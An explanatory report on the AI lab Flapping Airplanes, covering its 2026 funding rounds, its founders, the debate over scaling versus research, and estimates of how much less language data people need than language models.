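# Flapping Airplanes and its $180 million seed round for data-efficient AI

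## What is Flapping Airplanes, and what did investors pay for?

Flapping Airplanes is an artificial intelligence (AI) research lab in San Francisco. Brothers Ben and Asher Spector founded it with Aidan Smith in late 2025 to work on data efficiency (also called sample efficiency), which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. The founders believe that people need far less data than today's AI models, and that new ways of training could close much of the gap. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* gives an estimate of the gap as a factor of 100,000 to 1,000,000.

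The founders announced the lab on 28 January 2026, along with $180 million of seed funding, a startup's first large investment. Harvard Department of Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026), a notice about a former student, gives the reported valuation as $1.5 billion. The newspaper article was about billion-dollar AI startups without products or revenue, and Flapping Airplanes had neither. The company was two months old and had 11 people, or about $136 million of valuation per person, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026), a summary of an interview that Smith and Asher Spector gave on launch day.

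Flapping Airplanes deliberately had no customers. Smith argued in the interview that revenue forces a company to focus on delivery, which takes effort away from basic research. Most of the seed money would go on compute, meaning the processors that train AI models and the time to run them.

### The founders and the people they hire

Ben Spector, the chief executive, was 25 when Sequoia Capital announced its investment, and Asher was 26. Ben came from systems research, the part of computer science concerned with making software run fast on real hardware, and did his doctoral work at Stanford under Chris Ré. The investors write more about Prod, a student-run incubator he co-founded and led, which helps people start companies. *Better Wings*, the investment announcement from Alphabet's venture capital arm, GV, credits Prod with companies worth more than $50 billion in total, including Cursor,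 which makes an AI coding tool, and Etched, which designs AI chips. Index Ventures' *Taking Flight* makes the more modest claim that Spector played "a meaningful role" in the formation and early shaping of those companies.

Asher Spector studied statistics at Harvard and earned a doctorate in it at Stanford. He is a former North American debate champion. Smith was a student at Georgia Tech when he began working at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, where he spent three years. He had already founded a company, and he held a Thiel fellowship, a grant from the investor Peter Thiel's foundation for young people who want to build something outside the classroom.

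In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Sequoia partner David Cahn calls the company the "young person's AGI lab". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. The Spectors look for people who would once have pursued a doctorate or joined a quantitative trading firm, and GV mentions "high-school prodigies" and mathematics olympiad contestants among the recruits. One reason for hiring them is the belief that any clever and ambitious person can learn AI research. Another is the labour market, where the largest labs compete fiercely for the few engineers who have trained trillion-parameter models. Smith told his interviewers that Flapping Airplanes stays out of that competition.

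Smith said that the lab also hires experienced people, and Index Ventures describes a team that pairs established researchers with young ones. The IQ.wiki encyclopedia entry *Flapping Airplanes* lists medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics, informatics and physics, plus two US debate champions.

The investors' own accounts emphasize the people far more than the idea. Cahn opens his by saying that some founders are so good that one wants to "back them no matter what they are working on", and Index begins its announcement with almost the same thought. Mark Xu of Index had known Asher since they were students at Harvard, and Cahn had met everyone the lab had hired and nearly everyone it had interviewed. These accounts are promotional, written by people who had just bought shares. Even taken at face value, Prod's record is better evidence that Ben Spector can find and bring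 together able people than that they will discover a new way to train models.

The idea did matter to investors. GV presents the lab as a challenge to the "scale orthodoxy" of the big AI companies, and Cahn contrasts those companies' one- or two-year plans with research that may take five to ten years. Cahn argues that a lab doing this longer-term research should make many bets, each with a low chance of working. An investor who accepts that has to expect most of the lab's projects to fail, and is paying for the chance that one will be worth more than all the others cost.

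### The seed round

The most prominent seed investors are the venture capital firms GV, Sequoia, Index and Menlo Ventures. IQ.wiki also lists several smaller investors, including XTX Ventures and Conviction.

The firms disagree in public about who led the round. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and terms, and often invests the most. GV says that it led together with Sequoia, "with participation from Index and Menlo", while Index says that it co-led with GV and Sequoia. Both accounts may be true if the $180 million combines an early investment led by GV and Sequoia with a later one that Index co-led. GV refers to the lab's "initial funding rounds", and Sequoia Capital dates its partnership with the lab to 2025, whereas Menlo Ventures' *Flapping Airplanes* gives 2026. None of the firms has confirmed this explanation or said how much it invested.

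It is unclear whether the $1.5 billion valuation includes the $180 million raised. If it does (a "post-money" valuation), the seed investors bought 12 percent of the company. If it doesn't (a "pre-money" valuation), they bought a little under 11 percent.

### The October 2026 round

Nine months later, the lab raised money at a much higher valuation. Bloomberg reported on 21 October 2026 that Flapping Airplanes had raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). Index Ventures and Lux Capital led the round. Sequoia and GV invested again, Kleiner Perkins took part, and the chipmaker Nvidia is also an investor. Index lists its own post about leading the "$1B Series A", the round that follows a seed. This was the lab's latest known funding as of early December 2026.

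Bipsiq's *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion in Series A at $6 Billion Valuation* (2026), from a small funding-news site, gives the $6 billion as a post-money figure, lists Valor and Atreides Management as additional investors, and reports that Xu joined the board. If the figure is post-money, the new investors received about a sixth of the company, and the existing shares were worth $5 billion. Excluding the new $1 billion, the company's valuation roughly tripled. The usual statement that it quadrupled counts that money as part of the gain.

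The lab still had no product on sale. It had grown to only "a couple dozen people", a description that *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) attributes to Index. If that means 24 staff, the valuation would be $250 million per person, nearly twice the January figure.

The pitch had also widened since January, when the founders talked almost entirely about data. In October Asher Spector told Bloomberg that "demand for AI is going to outpace chip and data supply", and that getting 10 percent more performance out of each chip would be very valuable. According to Stanciuc, Spector said the company plans eventually to sell its technology to other firms to make AI cheaper for them to use. The Series A investors were therefore paying for work on both chips and data, so the $6 billion can't all be attributed to data efficiency.

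### Neolabs

Journalists and investors call companies like Flapping Airplanes neolabs, meaning startups that raise money to do AI research before they have a product. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal used the word for startups that "give priority to long-term research" (quoted in McIntyre, 2026, *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products*).

Some neolabs are valued far higher than Flapping Airplanes. Advanced Machine Intelligence, the Paris startup of the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, raised a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026, when it was less than three months old. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) puts its valuation at $3.5 billion before the investment. Counts of neolabs vary with the definition. Rojas cites one tally of more than 40 that have together raised over $40 billion since 2024, and another of 29 with $23 billion.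 Some have begun making sales. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised a $2 billion seed round, had reportedly passed $100 million in annualised revenue by September 2026.

Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data-software company Databricks, said in December 2025 that valuations in the billions for companies with zero revenue were "clearly a bubble", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was speaking of AI startups in general, a month before Flapping Airplanes made its announcement.

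### How developers train a language model

The founders want to change the usual way AI models learn. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, a piece of text that is on average a little less than one English word. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The parameters start out random, so the model's predictions are useless at first.

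Training improves them by trial and correction. The training program takes a passage that a person wrote, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and measures how badly the model did. The measure is the loss. For a single token it is usually

loss = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the model chooses among 100,000 tokens. An untrained model spreads its probability more or less evenly, so p is about 1/100,000 and the loss is about 11.5. If training raises p to one half, the loss falls to 0.69. A model that was certain and right would have a loss of zero. The program averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch of text.

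Next comes gradient descent, the standard way of lowering the loss. For every parameter, the program calculates a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. It then moves the parameter a small step in the opposite direction:

new value = old value − (step size × slope).

A parameter of 0.500 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.001 becomes 0.498. The program does this for all the parameters at once, takes another batch, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. The steps have to be small, because a large change that suits one batch can spoil what the model has learned from the others. This is one reason models need so much text. A fact that occurs once in the training data may barely change the model, whereas a person can often remember something after hearing it once. The Decoder reports that the Flapping Airplanes team is willing to consider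 replacing gradient descent altogether.

Developers train models this way in two main stages. The first, pretraining, uses the most data. The model learns to predict text from the web, books and computer code, often trillions of tokens in total. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer to each prediction is the next token. The resulting model can continue almost any document but does not reliably follow instructions.

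Post-training turns the model into something useful. Developers may train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding task, the score might depend on whether the code passes its tests. Asher Spector considers current post-training practice wasteful too. He complained in the TBPN Digest interview that developers mostly teach each task in isolation and that the skills do not carry over.

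### Data efficiency and compute efficiency

A model can be economical with data and extravagant with computation, or the other way round. Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A common rule of thumb for the computation in pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens processed,

where an operation is one addition or multiplication, and a token counts again each time the model goes over it.

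A model with 1 billion parameters that reaches a certain loss after one pass through 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations to train. A hypothetical new method reaches the same loss with only 2 billion tokens but has to go over them 50 times, so the model processes 100 billion tokens in all, which takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations. The new method is ten times more data-efficient and five times less compute-efficient. A company with plenty of text and a tight budget would keep the old method, but one with only 2 billion tokens would need the new method to reach that loss.

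Smith accepts that a model can be data-efficient without using less computation. He suspects that data-efficient models may turn out larger than today's, and he points to the human brain, which by his estimate uses more computation per token than current models do. If he is right, a breakthrough in data efficiency might not make AI any cheaper to run.

Asher Spector's 10 percent gain per chip is another kind of efficiency. Better software can keep a chip busy more of the time, so the same training run finishes sooner and costs less, but the model still needs as many tokens and operations as before.

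### The data wall

The case for using more computation to save data rests largely on the data wall, the point at which the supply of useful human-made training data limits further progress. Developers who build a larger model usually increase the training text in about the same proportion. By the rule of thumb above, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text needs a hundred times the computation. Companies can build more data centres to supply the computation, but the amount of text people write does not grow to meet AI companies' needs.

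Cahn thinks the industry has already reached this point: "There is only one Internet, and we've run out of it." He concludes that data, not compute, now limits further scaling. He gives no measurements to support this, and he had an investment to explain. His claim is also too broad. Private archives hold a good deal of text, developers can train on text written by other models, and in reinforcement learning a model generates much of its own training material by attempting tasks. The shortage most directly limits pretraining on public human writing, and AI could keep progressing even if that runs short.

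Asher Spector's second argument is that many organisations have only a little data about the thing they care about, however large the internet is. He described companies whose AI vendors ask for more training data while their internal teams are disappointed with the results, and he named robotics, scientific discovery and trading as fields where the shortage is acute. A robotics firm may have only a few hundred recordings of the movement it wants a machine to learn, and another trillion tokens of web text would help little.

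## Is GV right that AI labs hold to a "scale orthodoxy"?

GV justified its investment in Flapping Airplanes by arguing that the large AI labs treat artificial general intelligence as "strictly an economic equation" in which more power, computation and data produce more intelligence. According to GV, this belief turns research into an arms race, and the resulting models learn from more data than a person perceives in a lifetime yet still lack the fluidity and robustness of human intelligence. GV holds that the greatest breakthroughs come from teams willing to attack a field's basic assumptions, so it expects the next leap to come from "a different approach altogether" rather than a bigger cluster of processors.

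The labs do bet heavily on scale, and some of their leaders say so. The rest of GV's argument is weaker. GV gives no examples of the breakthroughs it means, and a model that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if its developer has enough data and processors. GV also sees "a stagnation of philosophy" inside the labs, although much of their recent progress came from new training methods.

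David Cahn of Sequoia makes a more careful version of the argument. He describes a scaling paradigm in which society puts as much money as the economy can muster into enlarging today's language models, in the hope of reaching AGI. Followers of the research paradigm think that AGI is two or three breakthroughs away, and would rather fund long projects than quick wins. Cahn also thinks the big companies could delay AGI by hiring researchers who would otherwise have done doctorates and putting them on near-term work, where corporate politics favours fashionable ideas. He concedes that the two paradigms overlap, because breakthroughs make computation go further and researchers need processors to find them.

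Cahn favours research now because he thinks data has become the bottleneck. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, was more optimistic in its report *AI in 2030*. It extrapolated the growth of computation, power and training data to 2030 and found that the possible bottlenecks in each could probably be overcome. Google DeepMind commissioned that report, so neither forecast comes from a disinterested party.

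### Sutton's bitter lesson and Sutskever's age of research

The classic defence of scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods exploiting growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that drew on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that building in human knowledge helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach of scaling computation.

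This is a narrower claim than the equation GV attacks. Sutton recommends search and learning because both keep improving as computation grows. He does not argue that more data is enough, and a new learning algorithm that needed less text and more computation would fit his advice. He warns that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run. That warning applies to Flapping Airplanes only if the lab copies particular features of the brain instead of using the brain as a clue to some more general method. Cahn even names Sutton among the people whose recent interviews drew attention to how inefficient today's models are.

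The other side's slogan is the "age of research". In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had since co-founded the research lab Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the years from about 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said it is now the age of research again, "just with big computers". He thought companies had liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. They could expect a better model from adding data and computation to a known recipe, whereas a research project might produce nothing. But pretraining data is finite, and he did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform AI.

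Sutskever's more basic complaint was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning they apply less of what they learn to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and the other does very well after 100 hours. He and Patel agreed the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever thought today's models resemble the first.

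Sutskever soon qualified his remarks about scaling. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) includes a clarification he posted two days after the article first appeared, saying that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. This is a weaker claim than GV's because it allows for years of further gains from the current approach. Sutskever also had an interest in the matter, since his company had raised $3 billion to do the kind of research he was recommending.

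### How much progress comes from scale?

The labs' spending supports GV's description. Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Alphabet, which owns Google, raised its 2026 investment forecast to between $195 billion and $205 billion with its second-quarter results. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the next generation of leading models requires "much larger base models", according to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building*. Pretraining produces the base model, so Pichai was talking about scaling in the sense GV means.

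Still, a lab can spend most of its money on processors and get much of its progress from better methods. Researchers measure the contribution of methods as software progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability. If a test score took 10²⁵ operations last year and takes 10²⁴ this year, software progress was tenfold. Anson Ho reviewed the published estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, and his best guess was about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because companies often keep their training computation secret, and partly because models soon reach the top score on most tests, which makes it hard to compare models over many years.

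These figures allow a rough calculation of how much progress comes from scale. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, puts the growth of compute at fivefold a year. Suppose that this holds for the largest training runs. Gains in computation and software multiply, so five times the computation, used ten times as efficiently, does what would have taken fifty times the computation a year earlier. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, which gives

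software's share of progress = ln(s) / (ln(s) + ln(c)),

where s is the yearly software gain and c is the yearly growth in computation, here 5.

| Software gain per year | Share from software | Share from added computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 30% | 70% |
| 3× | 41% | 59% |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 59% | 41% |
| 50× (high end) | 71% | 29% |

Ho's best guess is that better software accounts for more than half of progress. Older estimates attributed more of it to scale. *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, a survey of this research, cites an Epoch AI estimate for 2012 to 2023 that attributes 60 to 95 percent of progress in language models to computation and data, and 5 to 40 percent to algorithms. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI's groups data with computation, whereas Ho treats better data as part of software.

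Better data may account for most of the progress he measures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and tenfold progress a year would make the later model's training a million times more efficient. Their designs are too similar for algorithms alone to explain that. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web text with filtered text, much of it written by other models. They also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. In an early case, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the large model's capabilities and took about 3 percent of the computation to train. Such figures overstate the small model's efficiency because they leave out the computation used to train the large one.

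Ho's other explanation is that a few ideas become more valuable as models grow. He cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the curve to 10²³ operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of that gain came from two changes, the Transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the 20,000 figure is a long extrapolation.

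This history gives Cahn some support. Two research ideas mattered far more than all the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues examined, so searching for the next one could be very worthwhile. But those ideas helped so much only because companies kept adding computation, and a lab that had found the Transformer but refused to scale it would have gained little.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is a good counterexample to the idea that the labs simply build larger models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable. Post-training also uses a great deal of computation, so one could call this a different kind of scaling. Sutskever similarly told Patel that when a company finds a more productive way to use its processors,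 it becomes unclear whether it is scaling or doing research.

### Has scaling stalled?

AI progress sped up after 2024. The Epoch Capabilities Index, one measure of it, combines the results of many tests into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-4.5 scored 138. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. That is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out 15 months earlier, an increase of about 19 points a year.

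The index can't show how much of this came from scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of the four measures it examined and linked it to reasoning models. But several changes, some of them research and some scale, came within a few months of one another: developers did more reinforcement learning, models wrote out their reasoning, and companies let them use more computation when answering.

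Google DeepMind credited the above-trend performance of Gemini 4 Argon to more computation and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, found that AI had caused "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research and development. These statements suggest that conventional scaling still worked in late 2026, contrary to GV's expectation.

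DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, later called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His emphasis differs from the safety report's, but he may have been thinking of later work than the report covers. A company also has reason to sound cautious in a safety report and ambitious in an interview, so neither explanation settles how much of Google's progress came from computation.

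There is more detailed evidence about Anthropic, which gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal information. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

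Anthropic's safety policy also distinguishes research from added computation. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". To meet it, progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

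If METR is right, the choice between scaling and research is less clear than GV and Cahn suggest, because a lab can now use processors to do research. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said at a Berkeley summit that recursive self-improvement was becoming "a key component of the AI investment thesis". The Next Web reported that he also admitted that AI revenues do not justify current spending. A company that buys processors for this reason expects them to produce new ideas, perhaps including the kind that Flapping Airplanes hopes to find first.

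The year's most striking achievement was in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Less than ten months earlier, GV had predicted that the next leap would not come from a bigger cluster. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of the result to credit to scale and how much to better training, but it came from one of the incumbent labs that GV had described as stagnant.

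GV could reply that none of these gains shows efficient learning. Claude had learned from far more mathematics than any person could read. Mathematics also suits present methods unusually well, because a computer can check many answers automatically, which lets a model practise on enormous numbers of problems. Epoch AI makes the same point about programming, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The one measure on which it found no acceleration, WeirdML V2, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so this result is what one would expect if models had improved mainly where they can practise a great deal. But the test had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably, and scores were still rising.

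The reply fairly defends the lab's research goal but not GV's forecast, because a leap still counts if it takes a vast amount of data. It also assumes that the labs have made little progress on data efficiency, which may be wrong. Ho and his co-authors tried to break down software progress in language models and found that most of it came from needing less data rather than fewer parameters. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls this weak evidence, because the margins of error were very wide and small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed the result.

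Whether recent gains came with "ever more data" also depends on what counts as data. A model can learn from its own attempts at problems instead of from more human writing, but if it needs millions of attempts, GV's complaint about inefficient learning still applies.

### Investors with a stake in both approaches

GV belongs to Alphabet, whose chief executive wants much larger base models. Alphabet plans to invest about $200 billion in 2026, or about $180 million every eight hours, which is as much as Flapping Airplanes raised in its entire seed round. Alphabet can easily afford to let GV back the opposite view.

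GV points out that firms that backed the incumbent labs are also backing Flapping Airplanes, and concludes that there is plenty of room for new entrants. Sequoia is one such firm. *James Flynn*, a page on its website, lists Anthropic as an investment. An investor with shares in both kinds of company can profit whichever approach succeeds. Their investment therefore suggests they think a new approach has some chance of working, but it is weak evidence that the old one has failed.

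Flapping Airplanes is less hostile to scale than GV. In an interview a few weeks after the launch, Ben Spector said he would not frame the lab as "the antithesis of scale", and that being able to scale up its ideas mattered to the company. He argued that radical research is cheaper to test than incremental research. A small improvement to an existing method may look good in a small model and disappear in a large one, so confirming it requires an expensive experiment. A radical idea will usually fail on its first run, which costs little.

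This is a sensible way for a small lab to discard bad ideas, but it could also discard good ones. If Ho is right that some innovations help mainly at scale, a small experiment can make a good idea look bad or a bad one look good. He suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although reasoning training later became one of the main sources of progress. Flapping Airplanes would have to judge which failed ideas to try again in a larger model, and since October it has had another $1 billion to pay for such tests.

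## How much less data do people need than AI models?

Flapping Airplanes estimates that people are "100,000x-1,000,000x more sample efficient than existing models", a line that IQ.wiki quotes from the lab's website. The lab argues that models train on much of the world's recorded text, whereas people see "at most a few billion text tokens by adulthood", according to its description on startups.gallery, a directory of young companies. The lab also set up an email address for people who want to disagree. A few weeks after the launch, Asher Spector said some correspondents had sent very long essays on why the lab's goal was impossible, and Ben added that nobody had convinced the founders yet.

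The two statements don't fit together if one simply divides one amount of text by the other:

input ratio = tokens the model trained on / tokens the person has met.

If "a few billion" means 3 billion and the model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the ratio is 10,000, a tenth of the lab's lower figure. Thirty trillion tokens is typical of the larger training sets that developers disclosed in 2026. A ratio of 100,000 would require 300 trillion training tokens, and a ratio of 1,000,000 would require 3,000 trillion.

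The words "at most" probably explain the mismatch. Three billion tokens is about 2.25 billion words, at three quarters of a word per token. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours before turning 18, and would have to take in about 360 words every waking minute to reach that total. Few people talk even half that fast. The lab's few billion is therefore a very generous upper limit, and its range must be based on a smaller number.

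Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Sutskever, uses a smaller number in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood, assuming that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. Dividing 30 trillion by 200 million gives 150,000, which is inside the lab's range. Patel counts each word as one token. Converting words to tokens would raise the person's total to about 280 million and lower the ratio to 107,000, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

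Patel describes the difference as "close to a million fold". He says the most advanced models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio reaches a million only if a model is trained on 200 trillion tokens, compared with 200 million for a person.

### How much language does a person meet?

Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, made a more careful estimate in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023). He extrapolated from samples because nobody has recorded everything a person hears from birth to adulthood. His rough upper bound for speech is a million words a month, or 60 million words by age 5 and over 200 million by age 20. A keen reader who reads two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year. Frank's upper bound for a literate 20-year-old is therefore about 400 million words, or somewhat more for someone who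 reads constantly.

Some children may hear only 100,000 words a month. If they also read little, they reach about 6 million words by age 5 and 30 million by age 20. The two bounds at age 20 differ by a factor of 13, so the choice of person alone can change the answer by a larger factor than the one separating the ends of the lab's range.

The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article on a competition to train models on small amounts of text, compares 100 million words with what a child hears up to age 13. That is about 640,000 words a month, which falls between these bounds. The web essay *AI Learning Efficiency* uses a deliberately high rate of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, which gives a four-year-old 105 million words. This is more than twice Frank's upper bound for that age, but still far smaller than a modern training set.

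The table below applies the same division to several of these estimates, with Frank's word counts converted to tokens and Patel's figure unchanged.

| Language a person has met | Model with 10 trillion tokens | Model with 30 trillion | Model with 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion tokens (the lab's ceiling) | 3,300 | 10,000 | 33,000 |
| 530 million (Frank's upper bound, age 20) | 19,000 | 57,000 | 190,000 |
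| 200 million (Patel, to adulthood) | 50,000 | 150,000 | 500,000 |
| 40 million (Frank's lower bound, age 20) | 250,000 | 750,000 | 2,500,000 |

For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, the lab's range implies that a person has encountered between 30 million and 300 million tokens, which is believable.

### How much text do models train on?

Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so the best figures come from developers that release their models openly. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained both its V4 models, released in April 2026, on more than 32 trillion tokens. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 32 trillion for the smaller model, Flash, and 33 trillion for Pro.

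Other developers used less. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) lists stages that total about 8.2 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) gives 12.5 trillion, but that model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can pack several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the other tokenizers the developers tested. The smallest model in the family that *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes has only about a billion parameters, but its developers still pretrained it on 5 trillion tokens, 25,000 times Patel's figure for a person.

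Frank compared people with smaller models: OpenAI's GPT-3, which trained on 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which he says trained on a trillion. In summary, he estimates that the models used 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data as children, and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 times as much text as Frank's figure for Chinchilla. Multiplying his full range of 1,000 to 100,000 by 33 gives about 33,000 to 3.3 million, which includes every figure the lab claims.

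The lab's lower figure is therefore reasonable as a count of words. An 18-year-old with ordinary exposure to language has encountered roughly a hundred-thousandth as many words as the larger openly released models were trained on. The upper figure requires either a person who has encountered very little language or a model trained on several times more text than DeepSeek reports. Some unreleased training sets may be that large, but outsiders can't check. The exact number matters less for the lab's purposes, because even the lowest figure in the table leaves room for a thousandfold gain, which is what Asher Spector has said the lab is looking for.

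The count covers a model's pretraining but leaves out most of its post-training. It also leaves out everything a person takes in other than language, such as sight and touch.

### Why the input ratio is not an efficiency ratio

Between 2023 and 2026 the input ratio grew more than tenfold because developers gave their models more text. Nobody would conclude that people had become ten times better at learning, or that models had become ten times worse. Data efficiency compares learners at equal performance, so the proper ratio fixes the level first:

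efficiency ratio at level P = data a model needs to reach P / data a person needs to reach P.

The input ratio equals this only if both learners reached P just as their data ran out. For example, a person might be able to pass a reading test after 100 million tokens, while a model trained on 30 trillion might have been able to pass it after 300 billion, with the rest of its training going towards other things. The true ratio for that test would be 3,000, but dividing the totals gives 300,000. The input ratio can also be too low. If the model still fails a task after 30 trillion tokens, it needs more than that, perhaps far more.

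DeepSeek trained its Pro and Flash models on almost the same number of tokens, so the ratio of training data to a person's input is almost the same for both. But Pro has more than five times as many parameters, and DeepSeek charges about 12 times as much per input token to use it. If Pro performs better, as its price suggests, it learned more from a similar amount of data, and the ratio doesn't measure that difference.

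Much of a model's training text broadens its knowledge. A large model can answer questions about law, medicine, programming and obscure local history in dozens of languages, and it could hardly have learned those facts without training on text that contained them. Even a perfectly efficient learner that read only 200 million tokens would know little of what was in the rest of a 30-trillion-token training set. So no improvement in learning could produce a model with all of today's knowledge from only as much text as a person takes in. Asher Spector seems to accept this, since one of his hypotheses is that models trained on less data may know fewer facts but reason better.

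A fairer test would compare people and models on abilities that both can acquire from modest amounts of language. Frank notes that researchers often give models complex reasoning problems, whereas tasks for children are simple and come with a lot of help. He thinks much of the apparent gap may come from this difference. He still thinks some gap in input would probably remain after a fairer comparison, because adults could pass most of the tests researchers gave models in 2023, despite having encountered far less language.

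Frank also compares children and models that have had similar amounts of language. A child who has heard only a few million words can learn the rules of a new board game at school, while a model trained on a comparable amount of text produces at best incoherent autocomplete. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reports Frank making the same point. Toddlers begin to produce intelligible sentences after about 10 million to 30 million words, he said, but GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would be "a nonsense generator" after 30 million. This is good evidence that people learn more efficiently, but it doesn't show by how much, because we don't know how many more words the model would need to catch up with the child. GPT-2 is also an old design. Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the BabyLM Challenge, argue for training more models on 100 million words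 or fewer, partly so that scientists can make such comparisons.

### Models with a child's knowledge

One way to remove the effect of breadth is to train a model only on what a child is supposed to know. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) filtered a large collection of educational web pages to remove concepts, facts and vocabulary that American schools teach after fifth grade, when pupils are about 11. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.3 billion and 5 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining 88 billion tokens.

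By Frank's bounds, an 11-year-old has heard between 13 million and 130 million words. The filtered collection contains about 66 billion words, or 500 to 5,000 times as many. That is far below the lab's figure of 100,000, which suggests that much of the lab's figure comes from how much more today's models know.

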